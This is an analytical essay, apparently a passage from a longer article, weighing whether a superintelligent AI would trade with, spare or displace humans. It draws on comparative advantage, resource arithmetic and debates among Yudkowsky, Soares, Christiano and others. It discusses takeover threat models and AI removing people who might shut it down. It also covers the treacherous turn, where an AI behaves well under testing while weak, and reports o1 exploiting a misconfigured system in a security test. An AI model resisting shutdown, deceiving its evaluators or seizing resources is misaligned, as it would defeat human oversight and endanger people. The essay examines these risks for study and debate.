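The result also depends on what the machine is short of. If it had more land and electricity than its chips and robots could use, taking another field would gain it almost nothing, and it would do better to trade with the farmer.

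Horses are the usual example of workers who lost this comparison, and economists were discussing them well before the current argument about AI. Marginal Revolution's *Does the theory of comparative advantage apply to horses?* (2012) examines where the model fails for them, and quotes an account of how engines, particularly the tractor, reduced the need for draft horses, many of which went to slaughter. A horse could still work, and must still have had a comparative advantage in some task, but its work no longer paid for its hay. Yudkowsky explains that the usual arithmetic takes everyone's labour as given and leaves out the cost of feeding the worker.

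Yudkowsky also mentions the Europeans who took Native Americans' land. Native Americans' labour wasn't necessarily worth more to the Europeans than the land was. This is a closer parallel than horses, because Native Americans could bargain, sign treaties and fight, and they traded with the Europeans for long periods.

Being more productive rarely leads a strong country today to invade a weak one. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives several reasons. Hardly any country is better than another at everything, and none is 500 times better. Much of a country's value lies in its people and infrastructure, which an invader would have to win over or rebuild. Governments also fear losses and have to persuade their own citizens to support a war. Some of these reasons would restrain an AI while it still needed human workers and factories, but would weaken as it replaced them.

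The post concludes that comparative advantage will lead the AI to trade with people who already have guarantees protecting them, but will give no extra security to people who don't.

### Trading with ants

People who expect a superintelligence to trade with humans often get the reply that "we don't trade with ants". Katja Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, argues that this misunderstands our relationship with ants. Ants could do a lot of work that we would gladly trade for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, driving pests off crops and carrying glue into cracks too narrow for a hand. We can't take these services by force, because killing the ants would get us only dirt and crumbs.

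Grace estimates that ants could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean for $5 a day, while human cleaners in the United States cost about $35 an hour. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which costs around $3 if they accept sugar, and she raises this to $5 to tempt them away from foraging. A colony of meat ants takes weeks to strip a carcass. If it clears a 1.5-kilogram animal in three weeks, it moves about 70 grams a day, more than the 50 grams or so of crumbs that she guesses fall on the floor daily.

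Grace thinks we can't make a deal with ants because we can't explain it to them. They may also lack the memory to keep a promise for five minutes. Even a very simple agreement would help both sides. If ants could understand that leaving the house would get them a plate of honey in the garden, we wouldn't have to poison them. People and AI systems can already talk to each other, so they wouldn't face this obstacle.

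Grace doesn't claim this makes people safe. Ants can do things we can't, and at some point people may have no such skills to offer an AI. But she doubts this has to happen at the same moment AI becomes very powerful, and thinks people might keep a range of niche uses for a while.

One commenter lists four conditions for trade with ants. We would have to be able to communicate with them with little effort, they would have to keep their bargains, and we would have to find tasks that they did reliably. Most importantly, there must be no technology that could do the same work with fewer resources, including ants bred to eat less and accept a worse deal. The commenter expects this last condition to fail between people and a superintelligence.

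The reply then applies the conditions to *The Matrix*. The machines could offer to pay people to pedal generators. They could explain the job, and enough people would take it and turn up. The plan would still fail because an ordinary power plant would get about five times as much energy by burning the pedallers' food.

This is a good answer for electricity, where better generators already exist, but it is less decisive for other work. Nobody can yet build a machine that does everything an ant colony does for $5 a day, so Grace is probably right that we would hire ants if we could talk to them, though we would stop once such a machine existed. Grace and her critic therefore disagree mainly about how soon machines would have a cheaper substitute for people.

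Other commenters doubted that communication matters as much as Grace suggests. People can communicate with dogs well enough to train them, but they own and breed dogs instead of bargaining with them. Slave owners could talk to the people they enslaved and still forced them to work. On the other side, one commenter pointed to monkeys in Bali that steal tourists' belongings and return them for snacks. This is closer to ransom than to wages, because the monkeys hold something that the tourists want back and can't easily take.

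The machines might also be unable to trust humans. Some humans would certainly try to sabotage machines that had seized their land, and even a few saboteurs could be reason enough to get rid of everyone, just as most people would call an exterminator if one ant in a hundred chewed through their wiring. If the machines did keep human workers, they would have to subtract the resources spent on preventing sabotage from the value of human labour.

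Rob Bensinger, another commenter, argued that an AI that kept people only for their arms and brains would inevitably phase them out. He also doubted that an AI would ever be strong enough to take control but too weak to benefit from replacing people. A user called Teddy_ answered that AI couldn't yet do anything without people, and that nobody had explained how it would end this dependence. Nearly four years later, the companies that film plumbers and dishwashers are working on part of that problem.

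### The most efficient solution

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares extend the argument about generators to almost everything people do. In online essays that accompany their 2025 book on superintelligence, they argue that an AI wouldn't keep people for their usefulness, because it could nearly always find something that did the job better. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, they write, "Happy, healthy, free people aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem."

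Yudkowsky and Soares give two examples of existing AI performing better without a human partner. In chess, a human and an AI playing together beat a human alone but lose to an AI alone. Doctors who combine their own judgement with an AI's often diagnose patients less accurately than the AI does by itself. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a superintelligence wouldn't need human advice for a different perspective, as some people hope, because it could design many kinds of AI minds that differ from one another far more than people do and use less energy.

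*Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* argues that an AI that loves symmetry would have little reason to keep people, even though human bodies are roughly symmetrical and people make a lot of car wheels. It could rearrange the same atoms into much more symmetrical objects, or into better wheel factories. The essay makes the same objection to *The Matrix*, where machines use people for power, since there are more efficient ways to produce heat and electricity. Yudkowsky and Soares also apply this reasoning to the hope at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, that an AI devoted to truth and curiosity would keep people because they are interesting.

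The argument is very persuasive where an AI is free to build whatever it likes. But a better design doesn't necessarily make people useless. In the cat-video example, the person was 500 times less efficient than the AI and still found work. Inefficiency ends the trade only if the machine can turn the person's resources into something better and the gain justifies the conversion. The machine must also be able to build the better design, and for brains and chips, the hardware on sale is still far short of the best that physics allows.

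Even if a machine did need people, it wouldn't have to treat them well. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this case with egg farming. Hens are useful because people have no better way to make eggs, yet factory farms keep them in terrible conditions because that is the cheapest way to get a lot of eggs. Breeders have also changed the birds. Hens now lay faster than their ancestors did, and some chickens raised for meat grow breasts so large that they can't walk.

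Cattle farmers decide which animals may breed, since leaving it to the animals would hurt profits. Companies are also trying to produce beef without cows, and if they succeed, there will be far fewer cows. Similarly, an AI that valued symmetry and preferred human bodies would clone the most symmetrical person and store the copies using few resources.

The comparison with chickens may exaggerate how badly machines would treat skilled workers. A hen lays eggs whether or not she is content, but an engineer who is ill, frightened or isolated makes more mistakes, and a captive has reason to hide what they know. A machine that depends on human judgement would therefore have some incentive to provide decent conditions, but only for the people whose skills it needs, and only as far as better treatment improves their work. Chickens get better treatment when somebody with power cares about them, and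 Yudkowsky and Soares think that people would likewise need an AI to care about them.

### Wages when machines can do every job

So far the machine has been able to take what it wants. Many economists instead ask what would happen if people kept their legal rights and machines competed with them in a market. The most an employer would pay a person for an hour's work is then

machine's hourly cost × machine-hours needed to do the same work

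If a robot rents for $30 an hour and takes two hours to clean a kitchen that a person can clean in one, the person can charge up to $60. If the rent falls to $1 an hour and the robot can do the job in fifteen minutes, the limit drops to 25 cents. At that rate, the person would earn $2 in eight hours, which wouldn't pay for food and a room in most countries.

Machine time might stay expensive because other customers want it. Suppose a computer can earn $1,000 an hour designing drugs, and can do in six minutes the bookkeeping that takes a person an hour. Spending those six minutes on bookkeeping would forgo $100 of drug design, so a human bookkeeper could charge almost $100 an hour despite being ten times slower. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage*, from May 2026, similarly argues that scarce computing power will force machines to specialise. People would move towards work that needs judgement,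 physical presence and improvisation.

High wages would then last only as long as the shortage. If manufacturers can keep building machines, competition pushes the price of a machine-hour towards the hourly cost of building and running another machine. The world's AI computing capacity has been more than doubling every year, so demand would have to grow very fast to keep the price up. Cheap machines would also make most goods cheaper, so a low wage would buy more of them. But food needs land and energy, and machines would compete with people for both.

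Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a wage high enough to live on. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that about a fifth of people in Africa are undernourished, although each has a comparative advantage in something.

Wages could rise greatly if machines learned to do nearly everything but not quite all of it. If a product takes 100 equally long steps and machines can do 99 of them at almost no cost, people can spend all their time on the remaining step, and each can finish 100 times as many products as before. As long as customers want that many, labour limits production and workers can charge a lot for it. If machines then learn the last step, people lose this advantage and the cost of a machine sets their wages again. A small disagreement over whether any essential task will still need people can therefore lead to very different economic forecasts about AI.

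Maxwell Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, expects people to do better than horses did. Engines could replace horses almost perfectly, whereas he thinks AI and people will remain imperfect substitutes. People can also become more productive by using new tools, which horses couldn't. And because people own the AI systems, they can spend the profits on things that other people make. He accepts that his argument rests on economics and history, not mathematical proof, and that having work doesn't guarantee having enough to eat.

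Tabarrok's claim about imperfect substitutes is plausible for the AI of 2026, as the market for recordings of plumbers shows, but we can't assume it holds for a machine that does every job better and more cheaply. Better tools don't help much at that stage either, because a tool raises a person's wage only if the person adds something to it, and in chess people no longer do.

Some customers want a human singer, nurse or priest, and a machine can't meet that demand however good it is. A society of rich owners might spend a large part of its income this way. But these jobs depend on human customers with money, and an AI with no particular liking for people wouldn't pay extra for a human waiter. Horses survive today for a similar reason. A commenter on *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* suggests that we keep them because people enjoy riding them.

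Horses owned nothing, so they had no income once their work lost its value. People can own land, houses and shares in AI companies, and could live on rent and dividends even if they earned no wages. Those who own nothing would need help from the state. Property and state support may be the most reliable sources of income under full automation, since neither depends on a person's skills.

Human owners would need courts and police to protect their property. AI systems that traded with one another might want secure property rights too, and might leave human property alone to avoid unsettling the system. But legal systems have often protected some owners and excluded others, and machines strong enough to control the courts could agree to respect one another's property without respecting ours.

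## Displacement and raw materials

People without useful work or enforceable property could still survive if powerful machines left them alone. Researchers who fear an indifferent optimizer, a system that pursues its goal efficiently and gives human welfare no weight, doubt that it would. They expect people to die because the system puts the resources they need to other uses, rather than to be kept captive.

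### Made of atoms

The best-known statement of this view is in Yudkowsky's (2008) chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He wrote that an AI would have no feelings about people either way, but that they are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else". This line follows a story in which an AI works out how proteins fold, orders custom molecules by courier and, within about a week, has machines that build things atom by atom. Such an AI could rearrange all the matter in the solar system, and people would survive only if its goals gave it a reason to leave them in place. Yudkowsky himself wanted to build advanced AI, and had founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to create a safe version of it, as *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* recounts.

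Yudkowsky later restated the idea in economic terms, using the example of a paperclip maximizer, an AI whose only goal is to make as many paper clips as possible. Leaving a person alive has an opportunity cost for this AI, because it could make paper clips from that person's atoms. The economist Bryan Caplan (2016), replying to a list of Yudkowsky's claims, agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but found some of the accompanying philosophy too full of jargon to judge.

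The atoms in human bodies are a small part of a longer argument in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014) sets out in steps. The first superintelligence might gain a decisive lead. It could have almost any goal, since intelligence doesn't guarantee good values. More resources would probably help it achieve whatever goal it had, an idea called instrumental convergence. People contain "conveniently located atoms" and depend on many other resources nearby. The first superintelligence could therefore have both the power and a reason to act in ways that cause human extinction.

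*Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (Agar, 2016) quotes a passage in which Bostrom gives a second motive, describing people as potential threats as well as physical resources. In Noema's interview *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, Bostrom mentioned the threat first, saying that a paperclip maximizer would prefer a world without people because they might switch it off, and that their bodies would also supply some atoms.

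More recent versions put more weight on infrastructure. In Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (October 2025), Soares explained the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He argued that an AI with strange goals could achieve more of them with more sunlight and more computers, and that its construction would kill people as a side effect, as building a skyscraper kills ants. *The Problem*, an essay published earlier that year by MIRI, the institute Soares leads, also predicts direct conflict over resources and control. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments intervene soon.

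### The matter in eight billion people

An AI that used human bodies for their atoms would gain about 4 × 10¹¹ kilograms of material, since there are 8.3 billion people and the average person, counting children, weighs about 50 kilograms. Packed together, the bodies would fill a cube about 750 metres on a side.

| Element | Share of body mass | Total in all people (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
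| Oxygen | 65% | 270 |
| Carbon | 18% | 75 |
| Hydrogen | 10% | 41 |
| Nitrogen | 3% | 12 |
| Calcium | 1.5% | 6 |
| Phosphorus | 1% | 4 |
| Everything else | 1.5% | 6 |

The air contains roughly 900 billion tonnes of carbon as carbon dioxide, about 12,000 times as much carbon as all human bodies. In less than three days, burning fossil fuels releases as much carbon as all human bodies contain. Our bodies make up about one part in 14 trillion of the Earth's mass, which is 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms.

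Human bodies would be an especially poor source of material for a paperclip maximizer. The average body contains about 3 grams of iron, enough for perhaps three paper clips. All human bodies together contain 25,000 tonnes, and the world's steelworks produce that much metal in about seven minutes. Bodies look most useful as a source of phosphorus, but they contain only about as much as is currently mined in seven weeks.

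Bostrom's word "conveniently" is also doubtful. A body contains carbon in a far more concentrated form than the air does, but coal is more concentrated still, and it is easier to collect because people can flee.

A small supply may still be worth taking. Soares has pointed out that an indifferent AI could use both people and asteroids. It would collect any material that was worth more to it than the resources used in collecting it. But an AI with a limited number of digging machines would send them to the richest deposits first, and it would get to people late because they would resist.

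Taking matter apart and rebuilding it also requires energy. *Against Planet-Eating Nanoreplicators*, a forum post, considers what could power microscopic machines that copy themselves from whatever they find. Fuel for nuclear fission is scarce in most places, and fusion reactors are hard to build even at building scale. That leaves sunlight, which would limit how fast the machines could spread no matter how much carbon they had.

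The energy stored in all human bodies would meet the world's energy demand for only about three days, but plants store far more. Soares once estimated from memory that burning a square metre of the living world would yield ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on it. That estimate is fairly accurate. Plants contain about 450 billion tonnes of carbon, and burning them all would release about as much energy as the land receives from the sun in eight days. An AI in a great hurry might want that energy, but it could burn the plants only once, whereas it could keep collecting sunlight.

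The atoms line therefore works better as a description of indifference than as a forecast that an AI would mine human bodies. An AI would gain much more from the land people occupy and the resources they use than from their bodies.

### From expansion to displacement

Habitat loss is a better comparison than mining. Planters in Borneo clear forest to grow oil palms, which kills orangutans that live there. The planters need nothing from the orangutans, and most probably bear them no ill will. Bostrom made a related point about great apes on the Oxford University Press blog (2014). He asked whether other apes couldn't just bash our skulls in if they felt that we were encroaching on their territory. They are stronger than we are, but we plan better.

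**Land.** A square metre of land receives roughly 190 W of sunlight, averaged over day, night and weather, which a 20%-efficient solar panel would turn into 38 W of electricity. Panels covering all the world's cropland would produce about 600 terawatts, some 30 times as much power as people use today from all sources. Panels covering all land would produce about 300 times as much as people use. If machines' energy use started at humanity's present level and doubled every year, they would need an area equal to all our cropland after five years and all the land on Earth soon after eight. They might well start with deserts, where few people live, but at that rate, leaving farmland until last would delay its loss by only a few years.

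**Heat.** Machines could save land by using fusion or beaming power down from orbit, but nearly all that energy would end up as heat on Earth. Supplying a hundred times our present energy use this way would add about 3.7 W of heat per square metre of the planet's surface. That is roughly the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, which climate scientists expect to cause about 3 °C of warming. A thousand times our present use would warm the planet by well over ten degrees and make much of it unlivable. Computers are harder to cool in hot surroundings, so machines would also have a reason to limit the warming or move their work into space, though they could probably tolerate more warming than we can.

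**Water.** Many data centres cool themselves by evaporating water. Removing a gigawatt of heat this way takes about 36 million litres a day, enough for the household use of 240,000 people at 150 litres each. Machines could use seawater or dry air instead, but this would take extra resources, so a system indifferent to people would do it only if using fresh water took even more.

**Supplies.** People in cities depend on electricity, fertiliser, fuel and transport, and machines could take these over without touching anyone. Electricity used by a new computing complex can't also pump a city's water. Machines might take much of what they need through ordinary purchases, by outbidding people for energy and farmland.

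**Interference.** An AI might also remove people deliberately to stop them from getting in its way. MIRI gives the example of an AI whose goal is to move a ball up a hill. To that AI, people who block the path are obstacles, like a wall, and so is anyone who tries to shut it down or change its goal. Soares adds that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a real rival to the first.

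These routes would matter at different times. People would pose the greatest threat to an AI early on, while they still control the power stations and chip factories. The AI would run short of land and start to overheat the planet only after an enormous expansion.

Different kinds of displacement would leave different numbers of survivors. Habitat loss often leaves some animals alive in places that nobody wants, and people can live almost anywhere, from the Arctic to the Sahara. Losing farmland and water could kill billions and still leave small groups in the mountains. Extreme heat or the loss of sunlight would be much harder to escape. The case for complete extinction therefore depends on the machine intelligence expanding to the scale of the whole planet or beyond, or deliberately removing people.

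### The price of sunlight

Some people think this expansion would leave the Earth alone, because the solar system is so big that superintelligences would have no need for our small part of it. Yudkowsky attributes this argument to effective accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible.

Yudkowsky answers with a calculation. Suppose that machines surround the Sun with a Dyson shell, a vast array of collectors that captures all its light. To keep the Earth lit, they would have to leave a gap. The Earth has a radius R of 6.4 × 10⁶ metres and orbits at a distance d of 1.5 × 10¹¹ metres, so the fraction of the Sun's light that reaches it is

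πR² / 4πd² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about one part in 2.2 billion. Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, had a fortune of around $170 billion when Yudkowsky was writing, and the same fraction of it is $77. Arnault could easily afford to send you $77, but you shouldn't expect him to.

Yudkowsky accepts that rich people give away large sums, but says his comparison concerns only goals that Arnault doesn't share. Arnault could afford almost any single thing costing $77, but his wealth doesn't make him want to buy it. He also couldn't buy every such thing, because he would run out of money before he had bought three billion of them.

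If a superintelligence did care about people, it could keep them alive on far less sunlight than the Earth receives. Yudkowsky counts 100 watts per person, or 800 gigawatts for everyone, which covers only the energy in their food. Growing the food in fields would take about 200 times as much sunlight, but this is still only a thousandth of what the Earth receives, and the rest keeps the planet warm.

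Machines might alter the Sun itself. *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes star lifting, a proposal to pull hydrogen out of a star and fuse it in reactors that waste less energy. Machines that did this to the Sun would have to light the Earth some other way.

The calculation assumes that the machines would want all the Sun's energy. Yudkowsky defends this assumption partly by pointing to what AI companies reward. He argues that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. He also describes a 2024 security test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a server and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The server had failed to start, so the model scanned the network, found a badly configured control system,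 and used it to start a new copy with a command that printed the text.

This example shows persistence, but o1 had no further use for the network once it had the text. Stockfish, the chess program that Yudkowsky also mentions, fights for every pawn but never tries to acquire a second computer. A system can pursue a limited goal very hard and then stop. Yudkowsky's more relevant arguments are that if an AI has a hundred different goals, one that always benefits from more energy is enough to make it seek all of the Sun's energy, and that even a lazy AI might build a helper that isn't lazy, because that could be the easiest way to get its work done.

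The Earth's share is tiny only for machines that already have the Sun. For machines still confined to the Earth, its land and fuel are nearly everything they have, and sparing them would slow their growth. Soares notes that such a delay would permanently reduce the resources they could reach, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of range. But that loss is very roughly one part in several billion for each year of delay, so an AI with plans on that scale could spare the Earth and lose about as small a fraction of its eventual resources as it would by leaving the gap in the shell.

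### A very small amount of kindness

If sparing people is this cheap, an AI wouldn't have to care about them much. Suppose that it values human survival at a fraction w of everything else it could achieve with all its resources, that its achievements grow in proportion to what it uses, and that sparing people takes a fraction c of those resources. It should then spare them whenever

w > c

With the Earth's sunlight as the only cost, w would need to be just above 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

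Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, has argued that people have a real chance of surviving an AI takeover because sparing them would take few of the AI's resources. He still thought a takeover was reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, but put the chance nearer 50% than 99%. Carl Shulman, another researcher, broadly agreed. Ryan Greenblatt roughly estimated a 40% chance that more than half of humanity would die after a takeover and a 20% chance that more than 99% would. None of them found this reassuring, and people might survive only in something like a zoo.

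Soares replied that he had been explaining why a completely indifferent AI would kill people, not whether an AI would be completely indifferent. *Its Favorite Things*, the online resource for the fifth chapter of his book with Yudkowsky, does also list as a central point that AI is unlikely to care about us "even a small amount".

Soares also objects that even an AI that cares slightly about us might not keep us as we are. People who liked some things about wolves bred them into dogs, and an AI with some fondness for human-like things might redesign us into something it liked better. In the formula, w has to be the value the AI places on the people alive now. If recordings or altered copies would satisfy the AI equally well with fewer resources, then under the formula it has no reason to spare anyone.

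But the comparison with wolves also supports Christiano. Wolves still exist, partly because some people want wild wolves and protecting a few thousand of them costs little. An AI might have several attitudes towards humans, including a reluctance to harm people who already exist. Language models learn from an enormous amount of text in which people express this reluctance. Soares doubts that predicting what a caring person would say makes a model care.

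Experiments are unlikely to settle the matter soon. A preference worth one part in a billion would almost never change what an AI does in a test, because other considerations would outweigh it. It would visibly affect an AI's behavior only if the AI had already met nearly all its other needs.

### The cost of a fight

An AI that did not care about people might still avoid attacking them while it depended on their factories and power lines. A failed attack would also warn everyone else. A reader of one of Soares's essays suggested that the first AI to try to wipe out humanity may fail, and that people would then treat every later system very differently.

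An AI wouldn't need to be far more intelligent than people to defeat them. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber people and control more resources, which would give them the advantage if they worked together.

*Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) argues that killing people could take fewer resources than any other way of dealing with their opposition, just as executing a criminal takes fewer resources than keeping one in jail. In the United States, death-penalty cases usually cost more than life imprisonment, but largely because of the trials and appeals, which an indifferent AI would have no reason to hold.

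An AI could contain people using fewer resources, though, by leaving them their farms and villages and watching for large industrial projects. If it already controlled the world's chip factories, preventing a rival superintelligence would mainly require stopping anyone from building new chip factories, which are hard to hide. Soares thinks killing everyone would be easier than running a monitoring system that clever people were constantly trying to defeat. He may be right if the AI can kill people quickly and safely, but a long campaign against scattered survivors could easily take more resources than watching them.

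### Whether anyone will build such a system

All these predictions assume a powerful AI that doesn't care about people, and many critics doubt that developers will build one. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects to the idea of an agent with one overriding goal. People and other animals have many goals that often conflict, and this inconsistency helps them adapt when circumstances change. An AI that pursued only paper clips would be stuck in a very narrow role. Language models, meanwhile, learn from texts that express many different human values.

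This is a good reason to doubt the paperclip maximizer, which Bostrom offered as a simplified example, but a weaker reason to doubt displacement. People have many conflicting goals, and many people care about orangutans, yet people still cleared much of the Borneo forest where orangutans live.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that an AI won't necessarily resist being shut down just because staying switched on would help it to achieve most goals. It may also have goals that conflict with resisting, such as respect for what people want. The same applies to resources. Taking a farm would help with most projects, but most people with projects don't steal farms. To predict that an AI would take one, we also need to know that nothing else it values would stop it. In their review of the arguments for AI catastrophe, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini likewise say that the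 prediction of dangerous power-seeking holds under certain assumptions.

Agar expects developers to solve the problem as they go along. He accepts that people could do little to stop a superintelligence that had decided to destroy them, but sees no good reason to think progress in AI will produce one. He thinks AI will gradually gain the ability to make plans and act on them. IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, could name New Zealand's second-largest city but couldn't plan a trip there. Agar thinks people will have ample protection because they will meet many clumsy agents before any capable ones.

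He was right that this ability would develop in stages, and today's agents can book the trip. Bostrom answers the rest of his argument with the treacherous turn. An AI with harmful goals would have good reason to behave well while it was weak, so good behaviour in tests might be poor evidence of what it would do once strong. Soares makes a similar point without assuming deception. Our ancestors' taste for sugar and fat led them to eat fairly healthily, and nobody watching them would have predicted that the same taste would later lead people to eat junk food.

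Philosophical Disquisitions points out an awkward consequence of Bostrom's answer. If an AI could always be hiding its intentions, no amount of testing could show that it was safe, and we might already have built a dangerous one without knowing. The blog suggests that a lot of reassuring evidence should still lower our estimate of the danger. That seems right, provided some of the evidence comes from situations where a hostile AI would find it hard to pretend.

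Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book concludes that the book leaves three questions open: how hard it is to give an AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Calculations about sunlight and carbon help a little with the second question, since an AI that still needs human power stations has more to lose from a fight than one that already captures the Sun's energy itself. They can't answer the first or the third.
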